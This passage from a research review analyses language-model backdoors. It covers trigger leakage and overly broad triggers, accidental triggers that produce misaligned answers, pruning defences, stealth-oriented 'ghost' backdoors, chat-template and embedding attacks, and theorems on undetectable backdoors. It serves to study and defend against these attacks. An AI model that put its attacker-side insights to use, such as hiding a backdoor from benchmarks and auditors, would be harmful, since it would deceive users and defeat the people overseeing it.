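Another problem for the conjecture is that the ToxScreen steering models rarely sounded strongly negative when the trigger was absent. Tone could still matter, since a small shift in the odds of "No" can change a multiple-choice answer without making a written reply sound negative, but this would have to be measured.

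#### An experiment that would test it

The direct test is to train the same behaviours without a trigger. For each base model, a researcher would make four versions: one that always gives the gloomy replies, one that always gives the neutral ones, one with the negative-sentiment backdoor, and one that always gives effusively positive replies. The researcher would train all four on the same instructions for the same number of steps, and repeat each run with several seeds.

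If tone is the cause, the always-gloomy model should score higher on TruthfulQA than the neutral one, probably by a larger margin than the backdoored model does, and the effusive model should score lower. If the always-gloomy and neutral models score the same, the rise in ToxScreen needs another explanation. A matching set of models that always comply with harmful requests would test the other half of the conjecture.

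An easier test needs no training, because the ToxScreen models are public. The right answer on TruthfulQA is mostly to deny something that sounds true. A researcher could write a companion set of surprising facts, where the right answer is to confirm something that sounds false. A model that had become more truthful would improve on both sets, while one that had only become more inclined to deny claims would improve on TruthfulQA and get worse on the companion set.

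The existing scores could also help test whether learned negativity explains the TruthfulQA gains. Even the strongest versions of the negative-sentiment backdoor worked on only 5% of triggered prompts in OLMo-3-7B and 8% in Llama-3.3-70B, two of the six models. If those two gained as much on TruthfulQA as the models that did learn to be negative, that is probably not the reason.

### Backdoors that barely move TruthfulQA

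Other studies found much smaller changes. The bad-reasoning backdoor lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's MC1 score by about one point, and Phi-2's two backdoors changed its score by −2.3 and +1.4 points.

The tone conjecture fits some of these results. Neither mentioning McDonald's, as one Phi-2 backdoor makes the model do, nor reasoning badly has much to do with contradicting people. Other results fit less well. Phi-2's other backdoor makes it refuse harmless requests, which might be expected to raise its TruthfulQA score if refusing and denying go together, but its score was the one that fell. He and colleagues' other GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor removed refusals, much as in ToxScreen, but the TruthfulQA score hardly changed in their study.

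The training methods may account for part of the difference. Phi-2's second round of training, which restored normal behaviour at full precision, could also have reversed a change in tone. ToxScreen's paired examples serve a similar purpose, but they are used in the same round of training as the poisoned data.

The studies' results may also differ less than their headline figures do. The changes of −7.5 and +10 points are the largest drop and rise among many ToxScreen models, whereas the GPT-3.5-turbo and Phi-2 figures come from one model each. A typical ToxScreen model's score may have changed no more than Phi-2's, but Hughes and colleagues plot the average change for each behaviour without stating it in numbers.

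## Why do answers change when the trigger is absent?

TruthfulQA questions contain no trigger, yet the ToxScreen models answered some of them differently from their clean controls. A model uses the same weights for prompts with and without the trigger, so a training step that makes the target behaviour more likely after the trigger also changes the answers to other prompts, unless other training examples counteract that change.

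### One step of training

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of how to stop models refusing harmless requests, uses an equation from Ren and Sutherland that describes this effect. After one small training step on prompt x with answer y, the model's log-probabilities for another prompt x′ change by roughly

Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and G measures how far the model's output for x is from the wanted answer. K measures how similarly the two prompts' outputs depend on the weights. A converts the change in the model's raw scores into a change in log-probabilities.

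If K were zero, training on x would not change the model's output on x′. But K is almost certainly large here, because the capital-city question is almost the same text with and without "Quartz ledger:". *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that in an experiment on handwritten digits, K stayed fairly stable during training, which suggests that training on one prompt would keep affecting the other.

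In a toy version of the capital-city model, let the log-odds of answering Quito instead of Lima be *b* for the ordinary question and *b* + *t* for the triggered one. Here *b* stands for the weights that both prompts use, and *t* for those that matter only when the trigger is present. At the start *b* is −4 and *t* is 0, so the model answers Quito about 2% of the time with or without the trigger.

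If the model is trained only on poisoned examples, each step raises *b* and *t* equally, because they contribute equally to the triggered answer. When the model answers Quito to 98% of triggered questions, *b* + *t* has reached 4, so *b* is 0 and *t* is 4. The model now also answers Quito to half of the ordinary questions.

Adding ordinary questions with the answer "Lima" lowers *b* again. Training can then fit both sets of examples only by returning *b* to −4 and raising *t* to 8.

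*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar split for real models. It suggests that fine-tuning on bad behaviour lowers the loss partly by shifting the model's overall tendencies and partly by tying new tendencies to features of the context.

### What the clean examples protect

The full training objective adds weighted clean terms to the poisoned one:

L = L(poisoned) + λ₁ L(paired) + λ₂ L(general)

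Each L on the right is the average loss over one kind of example. When the attacker mixes all the data together, the weights λ₁ and λ₂ are the numbers of paired and general examples divided by the number of poisoned ones. A ToxScreen mixture with 500 paired, 500 general and 111 poisoned examples therefore has λ₁ = λ₂ = 4.5. Cutting the poisoning rate from 10% to 1% raises both weights to about 50, which is one reason to expect less damage from poisoning less of the data.

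The paired examples omit the trigger and preserve the behaviour the backdoor is meant to change, such as refusing harmful requests. The general examples are ordinary instructions that preserve the model's usual skills and style.

Neither set covers everything. A question about vampires is neither a harmful request nor much like a typical instruction, so the clean examples influence its answer only as far as K links them to it. The loss can be close to zero on all three kinds of example while answers elsewhere have moved. (An attacker can also add a penalty for departing from the base model on clean text.)

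Side effects can arise in three ways, which a researcher can tell apart by testing a clean control and by adding phrases that resemble the trigger:

| Cause | Clean control, ordinary prompt | Backdoored model, ordinary prompt | Backdoored model, prompt resembling the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Worse than the base model | Worse by a similar amount | Worse by a similar amount |
| Leakage | No target behaviour | Target behaviour appears | Target behaviour appears |
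| Broad trigger | No target behaviour | No target behaviour | Target behaviour appears |

### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can erode abilities that its examples don't exercise, even when none of the examples are poisoned. In the clearest case, the Llama control fine-tuned on clean data fell 45 points on ARC-Easy, partly because of the answer format. Souly and colleagues suspect that better-chosen harmless data would have prevented the loss. The general term in the objective is meant to prevent such losses.

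A model can forget a backdoor too. Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the beginning of fine-tuning, then continued with harmless ones. After 100,000 harmless examples, the attack success rate had fallen almost to zero. An attacker who wants to keep both the backdoor and the model's ordinary abilities therefore has a reason to train on poisoned and harmless examples together.

### Leakage

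In ToxScreen, the target behaviour appeared without the trigger mainly in models with backdoors that remove refusals. The table shows how often each base model complied with harmful requests when it had the most effective of these backdoors.

| Base model | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 22% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23% | 82% |
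| Gemma-3-12B | 45% | 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 40% |

Hughes and colleagues describe the 8B and 12B models as partly leaking. They plot results for some clean controls but give no control rates to compare with the 23% and 45%, so the size of the leak is uncertain. Some safety-trained models comply with a share of harmful requests before any tampering, and ordinary fine-tuning can increase that share. The test sets were also small, at 100 to 159 prompts, so each of the two rates has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 10 points.

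Backdoors don't always leak. The OLMo model complied with 64% of requests that contained the trigger and only 1% of those that didn't. The other target behaviours leaked less. Without the trigger, the strongest negative-sentiment and entity-steering backdoors produced their target behaviour at most 3% of the time, and the misclassification backdoors did so at most 14% of the time.

One possible explanation is that the general examples work against the paired ones in a refusal backdoor. The general and poisoned examples all show the model doing what the user asks, so only the paired examples teach it to refuse. In a sentiment backdoor, the paired and general examples both teach a neutral tone. Training refusal backdoors with different numbers of general examples, while keeping the poisoned and paired sets fixed, would test this.

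Ordinary answers may have changed even though the rates for sentiment were low. If *b* settles at −3 instead of −4 in the toy model, the target behaviour appears on 4.7% of ordinary prompts instead of 1.8%, a difference that a test with 100 prompts could easily miss. But the same shift in log-odds would raise the chance of "No" in the water-into-wine example from 45% to 69%, enough to change the multiple-choice answer.

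### A trigger learned too broadly

A model can also behave normally on plain prompts and still misbehave on prompts its attacker never meant as triggers. Clean examples without any trigger do little to prevent this. Suppose that in the toy model "Quartz" and "ledger" each have their own number. Training with only plain questions as clean examples leaves *b* at −4 and gives each word a value of 4, so the total is 4 when both are present. "Quartz tally:" contains only one of the two words, so the total is 0 and the model answers Quito half the time.

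Khilar's decoys rule out that solution because neither "Quartz" nor "ledger" may have an effect alone. The model therefore needs something that responds only to the two words together.

In one set of ToxScreen models, the trigger was a group of phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". Hughes and colleagues tested the backdoor with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in training, so the attack worked only if the model generalised from the phrases to the man. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding "Donald Trump" or "Barack Obama" to harmful requests also set off the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. The paired examples had no trigger phrase, so nothing in the training data distinguished Biden from other American politicians.

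Backdoors with short triggers can also activate on other tokens. Hughes and colleagues added tokens from a pool of about 24,000 to test prompts, one at a time, and measured how often each produced the target behaviour. On the Llama-3.1-8B refusal model, the planted trigger succeeded 97% of the time, and the median success rate for the other tokens was 53%.

That median could reflect leakage, a broad trigger or both. The same base model's 23% rate without a trigger seems to suggest that adding any token raises the rate, but the two figures come from different scoring methods. The token search used a refusal classifier, and the 23% comes from a classifier that checks whether the reply carries out the harmful request. Scoring prompts with no added token by the first method would settle the question.

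The evidence for a broad trigger is stronger in Qwen3-4B's misclassification backdoor. Without a trigger, the strongest version labelled only 1% of harmful prompts as safe, but in the token search, 97% of random tokens flipped the label. If both results come from the same version, the model must have learned to respond to almost any added token. With a trigger like "pls", training could teach this, because the poisoned prompts have an extra token and the paired ones don't.

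#### Fragments of a trigger

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, cut triggers such as the word "BadMagic" into pieces and tested each piece on 50 harmful requests.

| Added text | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic | 70% | 50% |
| BadMagi | 40% | 42% |
| Bad | 34% | 26% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |

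The paper's conclusion that the exact form of the trigger makes little difference is too strong, because the shortest fragment, "gic", worked on only three of the 50 requests in Qwen. The paper also gives no success rate without added text, so Llama's 32% with "gic" might be requests it would have answered anyway. That can't explain most of the Qwen results unless adding "gic" lowers Qwen's success rate. If Qwen's rate without added text is near 6%, then "BadMagi" does act as a partial trigger.

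Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also reports that incomplete or corrupted triggers often activated the backdoor in models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In some models, a single token from the trigger was enough.

#### Near-triggers in Pythia

Souly and colleagues tracked how precisely a backdoor responded to its trigger during training. They took Pythia checkpoints from three stages of pretraining and trained each on ten batches of entirely poisoned text. The backdoor again switched the model from English to German, and the trigger was three Latin-sounding words. Clean accuracy didn't change, but similar-looking phrases sometimes caused the switch too, which lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat.

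The construction of the poisoned data may explain the difference. The trigger was placed at a random point in each passage and only the next 300 tokens were translated, so most passages also contained English text before the trigger. Even a fully poisoned batch therefore trained the model to stay in English when it had seen no trigger. But the batch contained no phrases that resembled the trigger and were followed by English, so the model was not trained to ignore such phrases.

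When training continued on clean text, near-trigger accuracy quickly returned almost to 1, while the attack success rate declined slowly. In other runs, where Souly and colleagues mixed clean passages into the poisoned batches, the trigger was precise from the start. They point out that an attacker has a reason to poison early, because later clean training makes the backdoor harder to notice before removing it.

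Fine-tuning can leave a similar gap. The Llama model tested on general benchmarks refused every harmful request without a trigger, but only 93% of those with a near-trigger.

### Triggers that nobody planted

A model can acquire a trigger by accident when bad training examples share a feature that the good ones lack. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. In one version of the training data, 20% of the recipes were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes for other dishes. They then asked the model questions unrelated to cooking, each with and without a mention of fish or the sea.

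When asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, the model never gave what the researchers call a misaligned answer, such as harmful advice. When the question was about a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. The rate for a question about making money quickly rose from 0% to 4.3% when the question was set in the maritime industry. The training data contained only recipes, so both the trigger and the behaviour had broadened.

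A second experiment mixed ordinary helpful conversations with programming examples that contained security flaws. The cue was a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string.

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, with cue | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

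These rates are averages over eight questions and three training runs. In an earlier study that trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, 20% of answers were misaligned without a coding cue and 65% with one. The two studies don't use identical tests, but the pattern matches the toy model's prediction that even a small amount of clean data removes nearly all of the general shift and leaves much of the part tied to the cue.

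Models trained on insecure code alone scored lower on TruthfulQA than the original model, with an accuracy of 47.4%. The GPT-4o model trained on fish recipes matched the original model's score. So did one that Dubiński and colleagues trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, although it still gave misaligned answers slightly more often with the coding cue (0.41%) than without it (about 0.1%). In these models, TruthfulQA scores fell when bad behaviour had spread to ordinary prompts, but did not reveal bad behaviour that still depended on a cue.

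The cues can be hard to predict. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched facts about Hitler's life, under a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. With that prompt, the trained model gave its name as Hitler nearly every time. A prompt telling it *never* to adopt unexpected characters often had the same effect. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across training runs that differed only in random seed.

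### Is the backdoor stored separately?

If a backdoor occupied a separate part of the network, a defender could remove it without harming the rest. Hughes and colleagues tested this by *pruning* the network (removing weights or whole components). They expected the backdoor to be concentrated because the model learned it from a narrow set of examples, while general ability, learned from varied data, would be spread widely.

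They removed *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and *MLP layers*, which process the information at each position.

For refusal backdoors, the result fits what Hughes and colleagues expected. Removing half the attention heads cut the average attack success rate from about 21% to 10%, and removing half the MLP layers cut it to about 7%. MMLU accuracy fell to between 0.43 and 0.45, about three quarters of its original value. For sentiment backdoors, the same treatment cut attack success from 46% to about 26% and MMLU from 0.58 to about 0.44. Hughes and colleagues consider this comparable damage.

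Guessing earns 0.25 on MMLU, so accuracy above that level is a fairer measure of general ability. By that measure, the sentiment models lost 42% of their general ability and 43% of their attack success, which supports the view that the damage to both was comparable. The same correction narrows the gap for the refusal models, which lost roughly 40% to 45% of their general ability, compared with 52% of their attack success after removing the heads and 67% after removing the MLP layers.

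Even that gap may not reflect where the backdoor is stored. A refusal attack succeeds only if the reply carries out the harmful request, and a damaged model may be unable to do that even if the trigger still switches off its refusals. A sentiment attack needs only a gloomy reply, which takes much less skill. When Hughes and colleagues removed 90% of the network, MMLU fell to chance, but the measured success of the sentiment backdoors rose to between 61% and 81%. The backdoor may have survived, or the judge model may have wrongly scored broken text as extremely negative. Pruning a clean control by the same amount and scoring its replies would help separate these explanations.

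The test shows that removing large parts of the network is a poor way to remove a backdoor. But the cuts weren't aimed at the backdoor, so a small set of components might still control it. To target the backdoor, Li, Han and colleagues searched for strings that act like triggers, found the neurons whose activity changed most when those strings were present, and weakened only those neurons, about 0.1% of the total. Across six models, this reduced attack success by more than 95% while keeping an average of 97% of normal performance.

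If removing a small part of a model disables a behaviour, that doesn't show that the whole behaviour was stored there. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined the internal features of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features could suppress it, and activating some of them could produce French or German without the trigger.

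Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found direct evidence that triggers and ordinary language processing share attention heads. They studied models whose developers had planted similar triggers during pretraining. They ran a model on a fake trigger, replaced one attention head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the foreign-language continuation became. They then repeated this without triggers, comparing English passages with foreign ones, to find the heads that normally set the output language.

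Between three and six of the ten most important heads were the same on both lists, while chance would give almost no overlap. For German, disabling the shared heads made both triggered and ordinary continuations worse, so a defender who removed them to stop the trigger would also damage the model's normal German.

This overlap may also help explain why side effects tend to appear in behaviour similar to the target. Training that reuses the model's existing components for German, refusal or tone can disturb its ordinary German, refusals or tone without affecting its score on a science test. But these language triggers are harmless and were learned during pretraining, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components in the same way.

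## Can a backdoor be installed at no measurable cost?

An attacker can install a backdoor without measurably reducing general performance if they can put it somewhere that ordinary prompts never reach. The side effects described so far come from changing weights that the model also uses when the trigger is absent. Two published attacks avoid those weights, so by design they cause little or no loss of general performance. It is much less clear whether poisoned fine-tuning can also avoid this loss.

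### Backdoors that ordinary prompts never reach

The chat-template backdoor, which makes a model give wrong answers after "please answer precisely", alters only the code that formats each conversation and leaves the weights unchanged. Without the phrase, the altered code produces the same text as the original code. The model then has the same weights and input as before, so its answers can differ only through randomness in how it generates them.

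*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* reports tests on eighteen models from seven families. Each model answered 500 factual questions with the original and altered templates, both with and without the trigger phrase. Mean accuracy was 0.896 with the original template and no phrase. Adding only the phrase or altering only the template changed accuracy by 0.017 on average, while doing both lowered it to 0.148.

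Even the 0.017 isn't damage from the backdoor, because it averages two conditions. In one, the phrase is present but the template is clean, so there is no backdoor. In the other, the template is altered but the model's input is unchanged. For the same reasons, the largest deviation, 0.060 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, must come from randomness or from how that model responds to a request for precision.

Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024), in *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, changed slightly more. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary and looks it up whenever the token appears in a prompt. The attack replaced only one token's embedding. In four models with 7 billion to 13 billion parameters, adding that token to a prompt nearly always produced the attacker's chosen sentence. On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding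 tasks, the backdoored models got the same results as the originals when run with the same random seed.

The equation for one step of training explains why. The only trainable weights here are one token's embedding, and a prompt without that token doesn't use them, so K, the link between the two prompts, is exactly zero. In the toy capital-city model, *b* would stay at −4 while *t* did all the work. (Some models use one table both to read tokens and to choose the next one. In those, the new embedding would slightly change every output.)

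A backdoor that doesn't lower benchmark scores can still make a model much worse for some users. The trigger in the main experiments was the token "é" with a space before it, which is the Portuguese word for "is". A Portuguese speaker could set off the backdoor in almost any conversation, but GLUE scores would not reveal this because the benchmark is in English. The template attack relies on this kind of ordinary use, with trigger phrases chosen because the intended victims would type them anyway. A more common trigger affects more users but is also more likely to appear in a test.

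### Training a model to stay close to its base

An attacker who fine-tunes the model can penalise any change in how it processes ordinary inputs. Hughes and colleagues tried this with what they call ghost backdoors. They trained the model to reproduce the base model's internal activity and output probabilities on trigger-free prompts, instead of pairing those prompts with suitable answers, so that it would learn new behaviour only from the triggered examples.

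Hughes and colleagues applied the method to four models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. They used two target behaviours (negative sentiment and removing refusals) and two triggers ("pls" and the group of phrases about Joe Biden).

Excluding the 8-billion-parameter model, the sentiment backdoors succeeded on about 68% of prompts with the trigger and appeared on about 3% of prompts without it. In the two smallest models, success rates ranged from 79% to 93%. OLMo-3-7B learned the Biden trigger (67% success) but not the "pls" trigger (4%).

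The refusal backdoors mostly failed, succeeding on about 9% of triggered requests, compared with 39% for matching backdoors trained without the penalty. Unlike the sentiment average, the refusal average includes the 8-billion-parameter model, but this explains little of the gap between the two averages. That model's success rate was 0% to 1% throughout, so leaving it out would raise the refusal average only to about 12%.

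The ghost versions of Llama-3.1-8B scored 23% on ARC and 25% on HellaSwag, while the clean control scored about 55% and 78%. Both tests normally offer four options, so guessing earns about 25%. The ghost versions had therefore lost all the ability that these tests measure, although Hughes and colleagues describe their utility as roughly halved.

### A real trade-off, or poor tuning?

The collapse of the 8B models is little evidence about whether making a backdoor stealthy reduces general performance. The penalty was supposed to keep each model's ordinary outputs the same as the base model's, and a model with the same outputs would score about the same on ARC. These models' outputs had plainly changed, so the training didn't do what it was designed to do. Hughes and colleagues reused settings that had worked for the smaller models, and they say the penalty destabilised training at this size.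 Repeating the runs with settings chosen for the 8B model would show whether the problem goes away.

The refusal results are harder to dismiss, because the same method installed sentiment backdoors in the same small models. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the penalty conflicts with the internal changes needed to switch off refusal. That is plausible, because a harmful request produces almost the same internal activity with and without "pls", so keeping that activity unchanged for one version makes it harder to change for the other.

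But they report only one strength of penalty, and a weaker one might have allowed the backdoor to be installed with little loss of general performance. Some of the failures may also have nothing to do with the penalty. In Qwen3-4B, the best ghost refusal backdoor succeeded 28% of the time and the strongest ordinary one only 22%, so refusal backdoors seem hard to install in that model with either kind of training.

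The soft-prompt attack can also switch off refusal without changing any ordinary output. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced one embedding so that the trigger token would make the model answer harmful requests. It worked on 60 to 96 of 100 requests, depending on the model. The models were older, and the test counted any reasonable answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. Still, the models refused normally without the trigger and lost no utility, so the difficulty Hughes and colleagues met comes from the way they trained the backdoor.

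Their paper gives benchmark scores only for the collapsed models, not for the working ghost versions, which would be the most interesting comparison. Ordinary sentiment backdoors raised TruthfulQA scores. If the working ghost versions don't, a careful attacker can train that side effect away.

### The undetectability theorem

Failing to find damage in an experiment doesn't prove that nobody could find it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors cause no damage that any feasible amount of testing could find. In their example, a company trains a loan classifier for a bank and keeps a secret key that lets it change the decision on any application by slightly altering the application.

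Let *h* be the honestly trained classifier and *h̃* the backdoored one. A test *A* may put questions to a model and then accept or reject it. The backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if every efficient test satisfies

|Pr(*A* accepts *h*) − Pr(*A* accepts *h̃*)| ≤ n^(−ω(1))

Here n is a security parameter, which grows with the length of the key. The right-hand side shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n, so for a long enough key the test is almost no better than random guessing.

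The theorem states that such a backdoor exists for every training procedure, under these conditions:

- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes them.
- The tester's running time grows no faster than some power of n.
- The tester sees the model's answers but not its weights.
- The attacker delivers the finished model, and its inputs are long enough to hold a digital signature.

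A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, though anyone with the matching public key can check it. The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest:

*h̃*(x) = the attacker's chosen answer, if x contains a valid signature
*h̃*(x) = *h*(x), otherwise

A benchmark is a test of this kind, in which someone asks a model a list of questions and compares its score with a threshold. If the two models score differently, at least one question must contain a valid signature. Whoever wrote that question would have forged a signature without the key, which the cryptographic assumption rules out.

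The chance of triggering the backdoor by accident can be calculated for a simpler version of the construction, which uses a secret checksum in place of the signature. Any fixed input passes an n-bit checksum with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With 128 bits, the chance that any of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions triggers the backdoor is about 4 in 10³⁵. If none does, the two models give the same answers and the utility cost is exactly zero.

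Therefore, no benchmark can detect every backdoor, and adding questions or subjects doesn't change this. Benchmarks can still detect clumsy backdoors, such as one that lowers MMLU by 20 points.

Goldwasser and colleagues also define a much weaker property, *statistic-access undetectability*, under which each of a chosen set of average scores, such as accuracy on a benchmark, differs by at most ε between the two models. This is enough for an attacker whose model is tested only on benchmarks. On MMLU, a loss of less than a point is usually within the margin of error, so the attacker needs no cryptography to hide it.

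### Hiding from someone who can read the weights

The signature backdoor is hidden only from people who can't look inside the model. Someone with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, much as someone who opened the chat template could read the added lines. *White-box undetectability* requires that no efficient test have a useful advantage in telling a backdoored model from a clean one, even when given a complete description of the model.

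Goldwasser and colleagues installed backdoors without measurably harming performance in a narrow class of models, including *random Fourier features*, a type of network with one hidden layer whose weights are chosen at random and never trained. The attacker runs the normal training on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling these from untampered random numbers would require solving lattice problems that researchers believe are hard even for quantum computers. One weakness is that anyone who sees a single triggered input can work out how to trigger others.

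*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to neural networks in general, provided that developers obfuscate their models before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its code is unreadable. The proof needs a strong form called *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which ensures that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of any two programs with the same behaviour and size.

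| Backdoor | Models covered | What the defender sees | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier with long enough inputs | Answers only | One-way functions |
| Tampered random numbers | Random Fourier features | Weights and training data | Hard lattice problems |
| Hidden check in an obfuscated network | Any neural network, if obfuscated | Weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |

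Language models need an extra step because changing even one letter of a prompt is visible, whereas an attacker can hide a signature in the last digits of a loan application. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume a *steganographic* function, which hides a secret message in ordinary-looking text. They illustrate it with a pattern of typos, in which a correct spelling stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. The released model contains an honest language model and a malicious one, and the hidden message selects between them. Without the message, the user gets the honest model's output, so the backdoor again does not reduce utility.

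This proof shows only that such a backdoor is possible, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. They assume the steganographic function exists instead of building it, and for language models they don't prove that someone who sees triggered prompts couldn't write their own. Developers normally publish open models as plain weights, so an obfuscated one would attract attention.

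### Poisoned data does not inherit the guarantee

In all these proofs, the attacker writes the trigger check into the model or tampers with the random numbers used to create it. Someone who only poisons the training set can do neither, so the model has to learn the trigger rule from examples, using weights that also process ordinary prompts. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that poisoning could achieve white-box undetectability, because existing defences find statistical traces of poisoned data.

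Kaneko (2026) proved part of that doubt justified in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose an attacker trains a model on m inputs, each labelled as trigger or non-trigger, and the model then responds correctly to new inputs of both kinds. The training procedure has learned the trigger rule from m examples, so a defender with m labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well. If the rule is too hard to learn, as recognising valid signatures without the public key would be, the attacker's training fails too.

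Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of sixteen numbers from 0 to 1,023, and a secret rule determined which lists were triggers. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The table shows accuracy after training with 10,000 triggers, compared with 50% for guessing.

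| Secret rule | Attacker's model, training inputs | Attacker's model, new inputs | Defender's model, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All sixteen positions | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised many of the training examples but did not generalise to new ones. The attacker never succeeded where the defender failed. This was also true for three published attacks whose triggers are sentence structures, writing styles or patterns of word choice. Attackers averaged 79% to 90% accuracy and defenders 80% to 88%. With these diffuse triggers, the models also produced the target behaviour on 9% to 18% of non-trigger inputs.

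The defender in this proof already has examples of triggered inputs. An auditor with an unfamiliar model usually has none, and Kaneko says the result applies to reconstructing a known backdoor's rule, not to discovering that a backdoor exists. The proof also doesn't establish a minimum loss of utility. A rule such as "look for this rare phrase" is easy to learn, and the proof doesn't rule out teaching it to a model without changing anything else.

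We can conclude very little from the theory about how much poisoned training harms general performance, so the evidence has to come from experiments. The best experiment is still the pretraining backdoor in Pythia-6.9B, which caused no measurable loss of performance on eight benchmarks, though this is far from proof that no other test would find a loss.

### When a defender can still win

The undetectability theorems concern a defender who examines a model before anyone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) considers an easier task, in which the defender has to decide whether one particular input is a trigger.

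In their game, the attacker picks an original function *f*. A trigger x\* is then drawn at random, and the attacker produces a backdoored function *f*\* that gives a different answer at x\* but disagrees with *f* on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary input or *f*\* with x\*, and has to say which.

Without limits on computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

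max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of yes and no answers.

A smaller ε, meaning that the backdoor changes fewer ordinary answers, helps the defender. The defender learns from the function's answers to ordinary inputs, predicts what it should answer on the suspicious one, and raises the alarm if the actual answer differs. The prediction is more reliable when the backdoored model stays closer to the original. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one ordinary answer in a million, VC × ε is 0.001 and the defender nearly always judges the input correctly. If it changes one in a thousand, there may be no guarantee better than a coin toss. An attacker who pushes the loss of utility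 towards zero to pass benchmarks therefore makes this defence easier.

In practice the defender's computing time is limited. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever the class of functions is efficiently learnable. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions that include indistinguishability obfuscation, that no efficient defence works for all programs of reasonable size. Large neural networks can simulate such programs, so the result also rules out a general efficient defence for them. But the attacker in that proof chooses the backdoored function directly, which someone who only poisons data can't do.

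A defender may also be able to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from a program that adds numbers correctly most of the time. Suppose the program works modulo 1,000, keeping only the last three digits, and might be rigged to get 417 + 258 wrong. The defender picks a random number, say 300, and asks for 417 + 300, which is 717, and 258 − 300, which is 958 modulo 1,000. The defender then asks for 717 + 958 and gets 675, the right answer, without asking for 417 + 258 directly. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

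They prove that related methods work when the correct answers nearly follow certain simple mathematical forms, such as a linear function or a polynomial. The methods need only the model's answers, so they work even against a backdoor that nobody could detect. But they depend on knowing how the answer to one question follows from the answers to random others. This relationship is known for addition, but nobody has found an equivalent for open-ended questions in ordinary language.

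## Can lost quality reveal a backdoor?

Hughes and colleagues conclude from ToxScreen's TruthfulQA shifts that a defender can use "basic utility monitoring as a defense", meaning that an unusual score on an ordinary benchmark could expose tampering. But the defender needs a baseline to recognize an unusual score, and under the paper's assumptions the defender has none.

The ToxScreen defender can read the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or trusted reference model and doesn't know whether the model is poisoned. Hughes and colleagues criticise earlier defences for assuming a clean reference model, which they call unrealistic, but they measured the TruthfulQA shifts against one, the matched clean control. To build that control, a defender would need the attacker's training set and would have to know which examples to leave out, which would mean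 they had already found the backdoor.

### What can a defender compare the score with?

Some defenders have more to work with than the paper assumes, because many people who share a fine-tuned model name its base model. A defender can then often score both models, but the difference between the scores combines the effect of any poison with that of ordinary fine-tuning. As with Phi-2, a ten-point rise on TruthfulQA may only mean that someone taught the model to follow instructions.

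A defender with the base model can also fine-tune several clean copies on plausible data and see how much their scores vary. If n clean copies have a standard deviation of s, and the scores are roughly normally distributed, another clean fine-tune of the same kind should land within this distance of their average 95% of the time:

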